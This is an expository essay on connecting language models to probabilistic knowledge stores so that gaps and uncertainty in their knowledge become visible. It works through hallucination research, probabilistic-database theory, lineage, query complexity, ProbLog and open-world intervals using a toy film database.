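# Pairing language models with uncertain knowledge stores to make missing knowledge visible

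## The idea and the argument for it

A language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text which words tend to follow which, and answers questions by generating new text. The facts it can produce without looking anything up are its parametric knowledge. They are stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can read them off as a list. A knowledge store is a collection of facts outside the weights that a person can read one at a time. An uncertain knowledge store also attaches a probability, or a range of probabilities, to its facts, ideally with a note of where each fact came from. Several groups of researchers have proposed connecting language models to knowledge stores. This might make answers more accurate. The more ambitious hope is that anyone could then see which facts the system has on record, how certain each fact is, and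 what is missing.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title and year, all wrong.

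Someone who had asked for the birthday once would have seen only a date in the requested format. The program might have recalled it, fetched it from a web page or made it up, and the four digits would look the same in each case. Asking again exposed the guess only because the dates disagreed. But as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, a wrong answer need not come from random guessing, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will pass any check that looks for disagreement.

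Kalai and colleagues trace such errors, which the field calls hallucinations, to two causes. One lies in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the general distribution of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a date that it has not memorised. To make this precise, they compare generating statements with the easier job of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Write V for the set of valid statements and E for the set of plausible errors. Then

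generation error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The sorting test uses an even mix of true statements and random errors, and the model counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The term δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training distribution, and "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that it is small after pretraining. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. A model that cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones must therefore produce many wrong ones. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

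The other cause is grading. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty. This cause can be fixed, at least in principle. A program that always replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, and the bound above applies to pretrained models but not to every finished product.

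Recent scores suggest that developers have partly fixed this. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions across 42 topics that measures both recall and the recognition of knowledge gaps. It deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. On Artificial Analysis' October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the top model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67 (correct answers minus wrong ones). It therefore answers about 12% of questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it fails to get right. Two Gemini 4 models give wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they fail to answer correctly, which shows that models can decline to answer. But the score does not measure whether a refusal identifies what is missing, or why.

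### Facts, graphs and retrieval

Most stores break knowledge into small statements with a subject, a relation and an object. A store of such statements is a knowledge graph. The subjects and objects are its nodes, and the relations are labelled arrows between them. Forbus, in *The importance of knowledge bases for artificial intelligence in science*, splits the sentence "Paris is a city in the country of France" into five statements. One node is a city, another is a country, the first has the name "Paris", the second has the name "France", and the first lies in the second. Keeping each node separate from its name lets a store hold two different people called Smith.

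A toy film database from Ceylan, Darwiche and Van den Broeck's *Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (2016) adds probabilities. It has two tables. One lists who acted in what:

| Actor | Film | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| W. Smith | Ali | 0.9 |
| W. Smith | Shark Tale | 0.8 |
| J. Smith | Ali | 0.6 |
| Arquette | Scream | 0.7 |
| Pitt | Mr and Mrs Smith | 0.5 |
| Jolie | Mr and Mrs Smith | 0.7 |
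| Jolie | Shark Tale | 0.9 |

The other lists who is a couple with whom:

| Person | Person | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt | Aniston | 0.9 |
| Pitt | Jolie | 0.8 |
| Kunis | Kutcher | 0.7 |
| Arquette | Cox | 0.6 |
| Thornton | Jolie | 0.6 |

This is a probabilistic database, so it describes many possible worlds, each a different choice of which rows are true. Suppose someone asks whether Pitt and Jolie are a couple who acted in the same film. The answer depends on three rows, and if they are independent, the probability of a yes is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28. Now suppose they ask the same about the two Smiths. The film table lists both under *Ali*, but the couple table has no row for them.

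A language model needs retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to use a store like this. In RAG, software fetches text or facts relevant to a question and gives them to the model before it answers. *Knowledge-Based Language Models* (Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2024) describes the version for structured data. The system translates the user's question into a query, runs it on the store, and has the model put the result into words.

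Ordinary web retrieval reduces errors but leaves many in place. *HalluHard* (2026) tested models in 950 conversations on law, research, medicine and coding, with instructions to cite sources for factual claims. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time that newer ones have since replaced, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in just over 30% with it. The result shows that a cited source may not support the claim it accompanies.

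A good system handles uncertainty through calibration and abstention. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% turn out to be true. Abstention means declining to answer, ideally with a reason. Abstaining more often lowers a system's coverage, the share of questions it answers.

### What "legible ignorance" means

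Ignorance is legible when a system records missing knowledge and doubt so that a person can find them, trace their cause and check them. In the film database, a reader can find the gap about the Smiths by looking in the couple table. The reader can also see its cause, which is that the database contains the film credits but not the relationship. Finally, the reader can check whether the row is absent or look for evidence that would fill the gap.

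A system can be right 99 times in 100 and still give no sign of which answer is wrong, so accuracy doesn't by itself make missing knowledge visible. A tiny store may mark its gaps clearly but be useless for most questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. It scored transparency (stating uncertainty, attributing claims, admitting limits) separately from factuality. In the first phase, the answers to many of the 22 questions were reliable and accurate, but the chatbots were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources.

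A general disclaimer such as "This chatbot can make mistakes" does not show where a model lacks knowledge either, because it applies equally to every answer.

The harder case is a confidence score with no stated cause. A reader who sees only the 0.28 for Pitt and Jolie knows to be doubtful but not which fact to doubt, even if the score is perfectly calibrated. With the three rows beside it, the reader can see that the weakest is Pitt's film credit, at 0.5, and that a cast list would probably settle it. Without them, the same score could equally well come from a shaky report about the relationship, in which case checking the cast list would be a waste of time.

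### The proponents' case

Suchanek and Holzenberger argue that nobody can list all the facts in a language model, so nobody can audit one. Nor can anyone trace part of an answer to its source, or correct an error and be sure that it stays corrected when the question is worded differently. A database allows all of this. They propose leaving language to the model and facts to the store, then checking what the model wrote against the store. They concede that the answers can only be as good as the data, and that the system has to recognise when the data cannot answer the question.

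Forbus gives similar reasons for using explicit symbols: people can vet them, software can reason with them, and they support explanations of how a system reached its conclusion. Forbus also judged that attempts to use language models as knowledge bases had "not been promising". That judgement predates current models and, given a recall score of 79%, looks dated as a claim about how much they can recall. However, better recall doesn't make a model's knowledge easier to vet.

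Eric Drexler's *Large Knowledge Models* (2025) describes a much larger vision. Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, imagines AI systems that have processed all publicly available information, so that the "state of knowledge, ignorance, and controversy has become transparent". Models would translate text into vectors, the long lists of numbers that language models use internally to represent meaning, and store them as distinct data objects outside any model. Each object could carry its sources, and curators could add, remove or update knowledge without retraining. Further reasoning would refine the collection over time, giving more weight to claims supported by independent lines of evidence. Drexler expects many competing knowledge models, and wants them to record what people claim and on what grounds, without judging what is true.

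Drexler's goal is very close to legible ignorance, but his method is further from it. He prefers vectors because they can express more than words can, including ambiguity and conflicts between claims, and he explicitly distinguishes his proposal from another of the same name that relies on symbolic reasoning. People cannot read vectors, however. Although readers could inspect the source annotations, they would see the content only through a model's translation, and they would want to check whether that translation is faithful. Drexler argues from the abilities of existing components and reports no working system.

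*A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) starts from human readability. It proposes a shared body of curated knowledge that people can examine and verify, with language models as an early use case. The paper has 32 authors, including Forbus, and came out of a workshop of more than 50 researchers. Every piece of knowledge would come with its provenance (a record of where it came from) and the context in which it holds. The paper presents Cyc as the model to avoid. People have been writing down common sense by hand for that project since 1984, but its restricted licence kept most researchers out. The new resource would be open source, and a nonprofit foundation would run it.

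Much biomedical knowledge is uncertain, and Chaudhri and colleagues complain that existing reasoning engines cannot handle varying levels of certainty at the practitioner's discretion. They also think that subject-relation-object statements are too weak for much of science. For example, a drug may raise or lower a gene's activity depending on context, which a single arrow between two nodes cannot capture. They hope that reasoning over a better resource could pinpoint gaps for further research. Their views come from a workshop consensus rather than an experiment. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* offers some outside support. It calls a curated evidence database the most promising current approach to automated fact-checking, but warns that such a database must cover diverse topics, stay up to date and cope with conflicting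 evidence.

These proposals do not form a single design, and they differ even in how they treat probability. Suchanek and Holzenberger consider definite entries a virtue of databases, since a screw either belongs to an aeroplane or does not. That is fair for a parts list, but much less convincing for facts that software has extracted from web pages. Ceylan and colleagues have this second setting in mind, where the extraction itself is uncertain and the probability records that uncertainty. An uncertain knowledge store for a language model combines readable entries from the first approach with probabilities from the second. A rival proposal, Scientist AI, would instead obtain probabilities from the model itself.

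### Seven premises

For such a store to make ignorance legible to the person reading the answer, seven things have to be true.

1. **The store can represent missing knowledge.** The absence of a couple row for the two Smiths has to come out as "unknown". If the store returns "false", it has turned a gap into a denial.
2. **The store's probabilities are calibrated.** Of all the film credits that carry 0.7, about 70% should be real.
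3. **The system can compute and trace the probability of a compound answer.** The 0.28 for Pitt and Jolie has to follow from the rows, and the system has to keep the lineage, the formula that shows which rows the answer depends on and how.
4. **The system turns the question into the right query.** "Have Brad and Angelina worked together?" needs the film table and two particular people. It does not need the couple table at all.
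5. **The system abstains when support is missing.** With no couple row for the Smiths, it should decline to confirm that they are a couple, and give the reason.
6. **The answer follows the store and not the model's parametric knowledge.** A model that has read a great deal about the Smiths may supply the missing fact from memory. Some developers try to prevent this by training models to keep facts outside their weights.
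7. **A person can check the record and reads it rightly.** The rows and sources have to be available, and the reader has to understand that 0.28 is a probability and that an absent row is not a "no".

Database theory explains much of how a store represents gaps and computes compound probabilities. The remaining questions depend on the particular stores, models and readers, and only measurement can settle them.

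A failure at any one step can hide missing knowledge, and the answer may show no sign of it. If the store doesn't record the Smiths' relationship and the model fills it in from memory, the reader has every reason to believe that the store backs the answer. The model may well be right, but the gap is still hidden. If the probabilities are badly calibrated, the system will correctly multiply three wrong numbers, and the neat lineage it shows may make the result more persuasive than a bare guess would have been. Mistakes in translating the question can also make knowledge seem missing when it isn't. For example, if the system looks up the wrong Smith, it will find no row and abstain, although the right row exists.

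A chain of fairly reliable links can still be unreliable. If each of the seven links held for 95% of questions, and failures were independent, all seven would hold for only about 70%. Real failures probably cluster, so the figure is only a warning. The human link may be among the weakest. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, found that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems, in some cases "because they overlook cues signalling errors".

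## Probabilistic databases: many possible worlds in one table

In the film database of Ceylan and colleagues, multiplying the probabilities of three rows to get 0.28 for Pitt and Jolie is correct only if the rows are independent. On one natural reading of the couple table, the rows are not independent. Multiplying also gives the wrong answer to a slightly different question.

### From rows to worlds

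Van den Broeck and Suciu (2017), in *Query Processing on Probabilistic Data*, survey some twenty years of research on such tables. The simplest model they describe is the tuple-independent probabilistic database ("tuple" is the technical word for a row). It consists of a set of rows T and a function p that gives each row t a probability p(t). Every subset W of T is a possible world, in which the rows in W are true and all the others are false. One can picture a biased coin for each row, so that tossing all the coins once produces one world. No coin affects another, so the probability of a world is the product of p(t) over its true rows and 1 − p(t) over its false ones:

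P(W) = ∏_{t in W} p(t) × ∏_{t in T, not in W} (1 − p(t)).

A fact that has no row gets probability zero in this model, which is a closed-world assumption.

The film database has 12 rows and so 2¹² = 4,096 possible worlds. For the question about Pitt and Jolie only three rows matter, and these can be true or false in eight combinations:

| Pitt in *Mr and Mrs Smith* (0.5) | Jolie in *Mr and Mrs Smith* (0.7) | Pitt and Jolie a couple (0.8) | Probability |
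|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.28 |
| true | true | false | 0.07 |
| true | false | true | 0.12 |
| true | false | false | 0.03 |
| false | true | true | 0.28 |
| false | true | false | 0.07 |
| false | false | true | 0.12 |
| false | false | false | 0.03 |

Each line stands for 512 worlds, which differ only in the nine rows that have no bearing on the question.

The probability of a query Q is the total probability of the worlds in which Q is true:

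P(Q) = ∑_{W where Q is true} P(W).

Ceylan and colleagues ask whether *some* couple acted in the same film, which is a broader question than whether Pitt and Jolie did. The couple table has five pairs, but Cox, Aniston, Thornton, Kunis and Kutcher have no film credits in the database, so only Pitt and Jolie can satisfy the query. The query is therefore true only in the worlds of the top line, and its probability is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28.

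This definition gives a meaning to any question that has a definite answer in each world, but listing every world to compute the probability is impractical. A table with a thousand rows has more possible worlds than the observable universe has atoms. Software has to compute it another way.

### Lineage

The usual way goes through the lineage. To write it down, replace each "some" in the question with an "or" over all the candidates, replace each "every" with an "and", and strike out the candidates that have no row. For the couple question this leaves

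Acted(Pitt, Mr and Mrs Smith) AND Acted(Jolie, Mr and Mrs Smith) AND Couple(Pitt, Jolie).

The formula is true in exactly the worlds where the answer is yes, so the formula and a yes answer have the same probability. Ordinary database software can produce the formula with a small change. A query normally merges duplicates and returns each answer once. Van den Broeck and Suciu explain that without this step, it returns one line for every way of reaching the answer. Joining the rows within each line with "and", and then the lines with "or", gives the formula.

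Two rules then do most of the work. If formulas A and B have no rows in common, then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), and
P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)).

For example, the database lists W. Smith as an actor in *Ali* with probability 0.9 and in *Shark Tale* with probability 0.8. The probability that he acted in at least one of them is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98.

The same arithmetic also measures the value of checking a row. Confirming Pitt's film credit would raise the probability from 0.28 to 0.56, while confirming the relationship would raise it only to 0.35.

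### When one fact counts twice

Now ask whether Pitt and Jolie are a couple and Jolie has acted in any film at all. There are two ways for this to be true, one for each of her films:

(Couple AND *Mr and Mrs Smith*) OR (Couple AND *Shark Tale*).

The brackets have probabilities 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the "or" rule gives 1 − 0.44 × 0.28 = 0.877. That is too high, because the answer requires Pitt and Jolie to be a couple, and the probability of that is only 0.8. The rule applies only to formulas with no rows in common, but the couple row is in both brackets, so the calculation treats it as two independent rows. Taking the shared row out first gives the correct result, 0.8 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.776.

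The two calculations correspond to two orders of database operations. The database can match couples to films and then merge the results, or merge Jolie's films and then match. Without probabilities, both orders return the same answer. Van den Broeck and Suciu note that a standard database engine would normally choose the order that gives the wrong probability, because the other order has an extra merging step that takes time and gains nothing on ordinary data. A developer who just adds a probability column to an existing system and multiplies its values as the query runs may therefore get inflated probabilities.

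The mistake can be harder to spot. *SPARQLcirc* (Wu, Hernández and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a graph of drug interactions. Two chains of three interactions lead from aspirin to omeprazole, with probabilities 0.680 and 0.471, and both end with the same interaction, which has a probability of 0.85. Treating the chains as independent gives a probability of 0.831 that at least one holds, but the correct figure is 0.774. The wrong figure looks reasonable because it is below 0.85, the upper limit set by the shared interaction.

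In cases like these, counting a shared fact afresh for each route always overstates the chance that at least one route holds. Loops in a graph can cause a similar mistake. Aspirin has a direct link to warfarin, and a longer path follows that link, goes round a loop and returns to warfarin. The longer path adds no support because it already contains the direct link. In logical terms, "x or (x and y)" is equivalent to x, and Wu and colleagues use this rule to reduce infinitely many walks to finitely many.

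### Safe queries and hard ones

A query is safe if some order of operations gives the correct probability on every possible database. The question about Jolie's films is safe, since merging the films first always works. Safe queries are also fast to answer, and for a large class of them, Ceylan and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the number of rows.

Other queries have no such order. The standard example is

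R(x), S(x, y), T(y),

which asks whether there are an x and a y that satisfy all three conditions. Let R(x) mean that actor x has won an award, S(x, y) that x acted in film y, and T(y) that film y has won an award. The question is then whether any award-winning actor has appeared in an award-winning film. Working actor by actor fails, because two actors may share a film, and the film's award then counts twice. Working film by film counts the actors' awards twice instead.

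Van den Broeck and Suciu show that a fast way to compute this probability is unlikely to exist. Suppose all the acting credits are certain and every award is a fair coin toss. With n possible awards there are 2ⁿ equally likely worlds, so the probability of a yes is the number of worlds with a yes, divided by 2ⁿ. A fast way to compute the probability would therefore also be a fast way to count those worlds. Finding one such world is easy, because giving everybody an award is enough, but Provan and Ball proved in 1983 that counting them all is #P-hard. The class #P contains problems that ask how many solutions exist when each solution is easy to check, and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in that class. A polynomial-time method, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of rows, would prove that P = NP.

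For queries that join their conditions with "and" and use each table only once, there is a simple test based on the list of tables in which each variable occurs. The query is safe if, for every pair of variables, one list contains the other or the two have no tables in common. In the award question, x occurs in R and S, and y occurs in S and T. These lists overlap without either containing the other, so the query is #P-hard. Without T, y occurs only in S, which is also in the list for x, so the query is safe.

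Dalvi and Suciu, in *The Dichotomy of Conjunctive Queries on Probabilistic Structures*, state that the probability of any query built with "and" is either computable in polynomial time or #P-hard. They later extended the result to queries that also use "or". Suciu (2020) points out in *Probabilistic Databases for All* that complexity theory allows for problems of intermediate difficulty, but that this theorem rules them out here. Software can tell which case applies from the query alone, without reading any data. Kenig and Suciu (2020), in *A Dichotomy for the Generalized Model Counting Problem*, prove that unsafe queries remain #P-hard even when every probability is 0, ½ or 1, so rounding the probabilities doesn't help.

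Even ordinary queries can be unsafe. Suciu notes that in a knowledge graph, it is #P-hard to compute the probability that there is any chain of two links of the same type, such as one drug interacting with a second that interacts with a third. The question of whether some couple acted in the same film is also unsafe. For a single film with an uncertain cast, it has the same form as the award question, with cast membership in place of both awards. The couple question was easy to answer above because the tables are tiny. People will ask language models unsafe questions, so a store needs some way to handle them. However, #P-hardness describes how the work can grow in the worst case, and many individual questions remain manageable.

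### Computing the hard cases

One approach rewrites the lineage so that simple arithmetic becomes valid again. The formula for Jolie's films can become

Couple AND (*Mr and Mrs Smith* OR (NOT *Mr and Mrs Smith* AND *Shark Tale*)).

The two sides of the "or" can no longer both be true, so their probabilities add. The two sides of each "and" have no rows in common, so their probabilities multiply. The result is 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.776, as before. A formula in this form is a d-DNNF, short for deterministic decomposable negation normal form, and researchers call the rewriting knowledge compilation. They usually store the formula as a circuit, a diagram in which each "and" or "or" is a gate and repeated parts appear only once. A single pass through the circuit, from the rows up to the answer, computes the probability.

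Wu and colleagues build such circuits for SPARQL, the standard query language for knowledge graphs. Their method sends only ordinary queries, so it works on public databases whose software the user cannot change. They tested it on two benchmarks and on the 1.78 billion statements of Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. They compared one circuit shared by all answers with a separate formula for each answer. The more ways there were to reach an answer, the better the shared circuit did relative to the separate formulas. They assigned the probabilities at random, so the experiment tests the computation and not the quality of real probabilities.

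A circuit is easy to check, since a person with a calculator can verify any gate. But it can be far larger than the database, because the rewriting may split the formula repeatedly. According to Suciu, this happens even for some safe queries, whose probabilities are quick to compute from the structure of the query. For these queries, every circuit of the type that standard counting programs produce is exponentially large. *Towards Deterministic Decomposable Circuits for Safe Queries* (2019) addresses the open question of whether more flexible circuits would always stay small.

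Sampling avoids the circuit. The program tosses all the coins, checks whether the answer is yes in the resulting world, and repeats. It estimates the probability of a yes as the share of sampled worlds where the answer is yes. Van den Broeck and Suciu give error bounds that can be used to calculate how many worlds are enough. To come within 10% of the true probability in at least 19 runs out of 20, about 3,400 worlds are enough when that probability is 0.28, and nearly a million when it is 0.001. Making the estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many worlds.

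Sampling works well for questions of the form "is there some...?", but questions with "every" can be much harder. Van den Broeck and Suciu show that it can be NP-hard even to approximate the probability of a rule such as "every friend of a smoker smokes".

Another option is to compute a range that certainly contains the answer. For queries that join their conditions with "and" and use each table once, the naive calculation never comes out too low, in any order of operations. Gatterbauer and Suciu, in *Approximate Lifted Inference with Probabilistic Databases*, therefore run several orders and keep the smallest result as the upper limit. The same calculation gives a lower limit if the probability p of each row that occurs k times in the lineage is first reduced to 1 − (1 − p)^(1/k). In the question about Jolie's films, the couple row occurs twice, so its probability drops from 0.8 to 0.553,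 and the lower limit is 0.692. The true value of 0.776 lies between this and the upper limit of 0.877 calculated earlier.

The method matters to anyone checking the number. A checker can recalculate an exact result from the rows, and any mismatch means something is wrong. A sampled result may be 0.27 today and 0.29 tomorrow, and the difference could come from chance, a changed row or a bug. To reproduce it exactly, the checker needs the number of samples and the random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of coin tosses). Upper and lower limits are the same every time, but they are easy to misread. A range from 0.69 to 0.88 looks like doubt about Jolie, but it reflects only an unfinished calculation, and a system that shows it should make that clear.

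### When the rows are not independent

So far we have treated every row as independent. The couple table gives 0.8 for Pitt and Jolie and 0.9 for Pitt and Aniston. By the "or" rule, which we also used for W. Smith's two films, the probability that Pitt is in a couple is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98. An actor can easily make two films, but treating these rows as independent puts Pitt in two couples at once in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the worlds.

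If the table means "have been a couple at some time", there is no problem. If it means "are a couple now", and only one of the two can hold at a time, then the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities, 1.7, but no probability can be greater than 1. The numbers are incoherent, meaning that no assignment of probabilities to possible worlds fits them. The independent model still returns a plausible 0.98, so its output doesn't reveal the problem.

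One remedy is to add the rule "at most one partner" as a constraint, remove the worlds that break it and scale up the probabilities of the rest. Three cases remain for Pitt: only Jolie (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08), only Aniston (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18) and neither (0.02). Dividing each by their total gives 0.29, 0.64 and 0.07. The probability that Pitt and Jolie are a couple drops from 0.8 to 0.29, and the probability that they are a couple who acted in the same film drops from 0.28 to 0.10. The table also pairs Jolie with Thornton, at 0.6. Applying the rule to her as well lowers the probability that she and Pitt are a couple who acted in the same film to about 0.05.

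Alternatively, the database can treat the rows as competing options from the start. Van den Broeck and Suciu describe tables that group rows into blocks. At most one row in each block is true, the probabilities in a block add up to at most 1, and different blocks are independent. Such a table could not hold 0.8 and 0.9 in the same block, so whoever entered the data would discover the contradiction at that point and have to decide which number to lower.

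The two remedies can give different results even when the probabilities are coherent. Suppose Alice works at either Pixar or Brown University, each with probability 0.5. A block gives two worlds, each with probability 0.5. Two independent rows with a constraint give three worlds, each with probability one third, and in one of them Alice has no employer. The choice between the remedies depends on what the 0.5 was meant to express, which we cannot tell from the number alone.

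The independent model can be very unrealistic for large tables. Van den Broeck and Suciu imagine a table of a million people, with two conflicting rows for each person, each row having probability 0.5. The probability that a random world contains no conflict is about 10^−125,000.

Facts copied from the same page have the opposite problem, since they tend to be true or false together. Suppose Pitt's and Jolie's credits for *Mr and Mrs Smith* (0.5 and 0.7) both come from one cast list. If the credits are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.35. If Jolie's credit is true whenever Pitt's is, that probability is 0.5, and the answer to the couple question rises from 0.28 to 0.40. Without any assumption about how the three rows are related, the answer could be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so much of the apparent precision of 0.28 comes from assuming independence.

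For "or" questions, copying has the reverse effect. If W. Smith's two credits come from one page, the probability that he acted in at least one of the films could be as low as 0.9, compared with 0.98 if the credits were independent. Correcting for shared sources therefore means raising the probability for some questions and lowering it for others.

*Scalable Uncertainty Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) says that such dependence is common in real knowledge graphs and that supporting it in SPARQL is an open problem. Wu and colleagues' method also assumes that every fact is independent.

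### Writing the dependence down

Probabilistic programming languages offer a way to state how facts depend on one another. One of the best known is ProbLog, which adds probabilities to the logic programming language Prolog. *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2025) defines a ProbLog program as a set of independent facts with probabilities and a set of rules that are certain. Facts that depend on each other come from rules with a common ingredient. The shared cast list could look like this, where ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and":

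```
0.8   :: reliable(page).
0.625 :: correct_entry(pitt).
0.875 :: correct_entry(jolie).
0.8   :: couple(pitt, jolie).

acted(pitt)  :- reliable(page), correct_entry(pitt).
acted(jolie) :- reliable(page), correct_entry(jolie).
together     :- acted(pitt), acted(jolie), couple(pitt, jolie).

query(together).
```

Pitt's credit still has a probability of 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, and Jolie's is still 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. But the page is now either reliable for both or unreliable for both. The probability that they are a couple who acted together is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.35, up from 0.28, although none of the three original numbers has changed.

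ProbLog also accepts observations. *From Probabilistic Programming to Complexity-based Programming* (2023) explains that ProbLog combines the program, the question and the observations into one weighted logical formula, which gives the same kind of counting problem as before. If someone confirms Pitt's credit, the page must be reliable, and the probability of Jolie's credit rises from 0.7 to 0.875. If Pitt's credit turns out to be false, the probability of Jolie's drops to 0.525. In a tuple-independent database, checking one entry on a page doesn't change the probabilities of the others.

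For options that exclude each other, ProbLog has annotated disjunctions, which *A Table-Based Representation for Probabilistic Logic* (2021) describes. The line

```
0.4 :: partner(pitt, jolie); 0.5 :: partner(pitt, aniston).
```

makes at most one of the two true and leaves a probability of 0.1 for neither. As with blocks, the total must not exceed 1, so 0.8 and 0.9 are not allowed. The related language of logic programs with annotated disjunctions works in much the same way, and *Well-Definedness and Efficient Inference for Probabilistic Logic Programming under the Distribution Semantics* (2011) makes clear that independence there holds between the choices and not between the resulting facts. These languages still assume independence, but they let the programmer decide where it applies.

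Markov logic networks express looser connections, such as "managers are usually well paid", by giving each rule a weight. Suciu shows how to translate them into a tuple-independent database with a constraint, so the simple model can represent even complicated dependence. But Markov logic networks are harder for people to read, which is a serious drawback in a store meant to show people how certain each fact is. A weight of 3.9 is not a probability, and a rule with a higher weight need not be more probable than one with a lower weight. Van den Broeck and Suciu warn that weighted rules can partly cancel each other out, which may make a network impossible to interpret.

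Someone also has to specify how the facts depend on each other, and nobody can write those rules by hand for a billion facts. If each row records its source page, software could automatically add a "reliable" fact for each page. This would account for errors copied from a known page, but not for an error that has spread from one page to others without attribution.

It would also make some easy questions hard. Whether any award-winner acted in a given film is a safe query when each credit is an independent row. Once credits depend on pages, and several pages can support the same credit, the question becomes whether a reliable page lists an actor who has won an award. This has the same form as the earlier query R(x), S(x, y), T(y), with pages in place of actors and actors in place of films. For such questions, a store that accounts for shared sources may have to use sampling or give a range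 instead of an exact answer.

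## Missing is not the same as false

The film database has no couple row for the two Smiths, so the model in the previous section gives their relationship a probability of zero. The zero comes from the closed-world assumption, which treats anything the store does not list as false. It does not mean that anyone looked for evidence and found none.

Treating unlisted facts as false is sound where one organisation creates the facts and records them all. Ceylan and colleagues give the example of an airline's database, where a flight that isn't listed never took place. Company orders and university enrolments work in much the same way, but facts gathered from the web don't. The survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), by Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, lists several reasons why a true fact may be missing from a store of web facts. The sources may not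 mention it, the software may not have access to the page that does, or it may fail to extract the fact from the text. Most designers therefore prefer the open-world assumption for such stores, under which an unlisted fact may be true or false.

### The trouble with zero

NELL is a large store built by a program that reads web pages. Ceylan and colleagues queried it about whether the actor Robert Pattinson had worked for the director Catherine Hardwicke. He had, but the store lacked some of the necessary facts, so the probability was zero. The contradiction "W. Smith acted in *Ali* and did not act in *Ali*" also has a probability of zero, so under the closed-world assumption a reader cannot distinguish it from a true statement whose supporting facts are missing from the store.

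A zero also prevents learning. Bayes' rule for updating a probability on new evidence is

P(fact | evidence) = P(evidence | fact) × P(fact) / P(evidence).

If a fact starts at a probability of 0.01, and the evidence is 99 times as likely when the fact is true as when it is false, the probability rises to 0.5. If the fact starts at zero, it stays at zero whatever the evidence. Yet the programs that build these stores add new facts all the time, and each addition raises a probability from zero. Bayesian updating cannot do that, so the stated probabilities cannot be the beliefs the program is updating.

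Missing rows also interfere with learning rules from the store. Suppose a program is testing the rule that couples who appear in the same film are usually co-stars, and one of its training examples is that the Smiths are co-stars. Because the row recording the Smiths as a couple is missing, the rule gives this example a probability of zero. A rule's score is the product of the probabilities it gives to all the examples, so one missing row reduces the score to zero, however well the rule predicts the other examples.

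Listing every possible fact is not a practical remedy. Storing a probability for every possible pair of siblings among 7 billion people would take 7 billion × 7 billion entries of four bytes each, or 196 exabytes. Ceylan and colleagues estimated that this was about a hundred times the storage Google was thought to have at the time. A list of the actual siblings would be far shorter, but compiling it would require already knowing which pairs are siblings.

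### Intervals for unlisted facts

Open-world probabilistic databases, which Ceylan and colleagues proposed in 2016, leave the listed rows as they are and give every unlisted fact an unknown probability between 0 and some limit λ. Choosing a value for each unlisted fact produces an ordinary probabilistic database, called a λ-completion. The answer to a question is an interval from the lowest to the highest probability that any completion gives.

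For questions built only from "and" and "or", adding a fact can never make an answer less likely. Setting the probability of every unlisted fact to 0 therefore gives the lower end of the answer's range, and setting each probability to λ gives the upper end.

Take λ = 0.3 and ask whether the Smiths are a couple who acted in the same film. The lower end is 0, since the couple row is missing. For the upper end, the missing rows get 0.3:

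| Film | W. Smith | J. Smith | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ali* | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| *Shark Tale* | 0.8 | 0.3 (unlisted) | 0.24 |
| *Scream* | 0.3 (unlisted) | 0.3 (unlisted) | 0.09 |
| *Mr and Mrs Smith* | 0.3 (unlisted) | 0.3 (unlisted) | 0.09 |

The probability that they share at least one film is 1 − 0.46 × 0.76 × 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.71. Multiplying by 0.3 for the relationship gives 0.21, so the interval is [0, 0.21].

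Thornton and Aniston have no film credits in the database. For the same query, each of the four films contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the upper end is 0.3 × (1 − 0.91⁴) = 0.09, so their interval is [0, 0.09]. Both pairs get zero under the closed-world assumption, but the intervals reflect that the database contains two film credits that support the Smiths and none that support Thornton and Aniston. A contradiction still gets [0, 0], because no completion can make it true.

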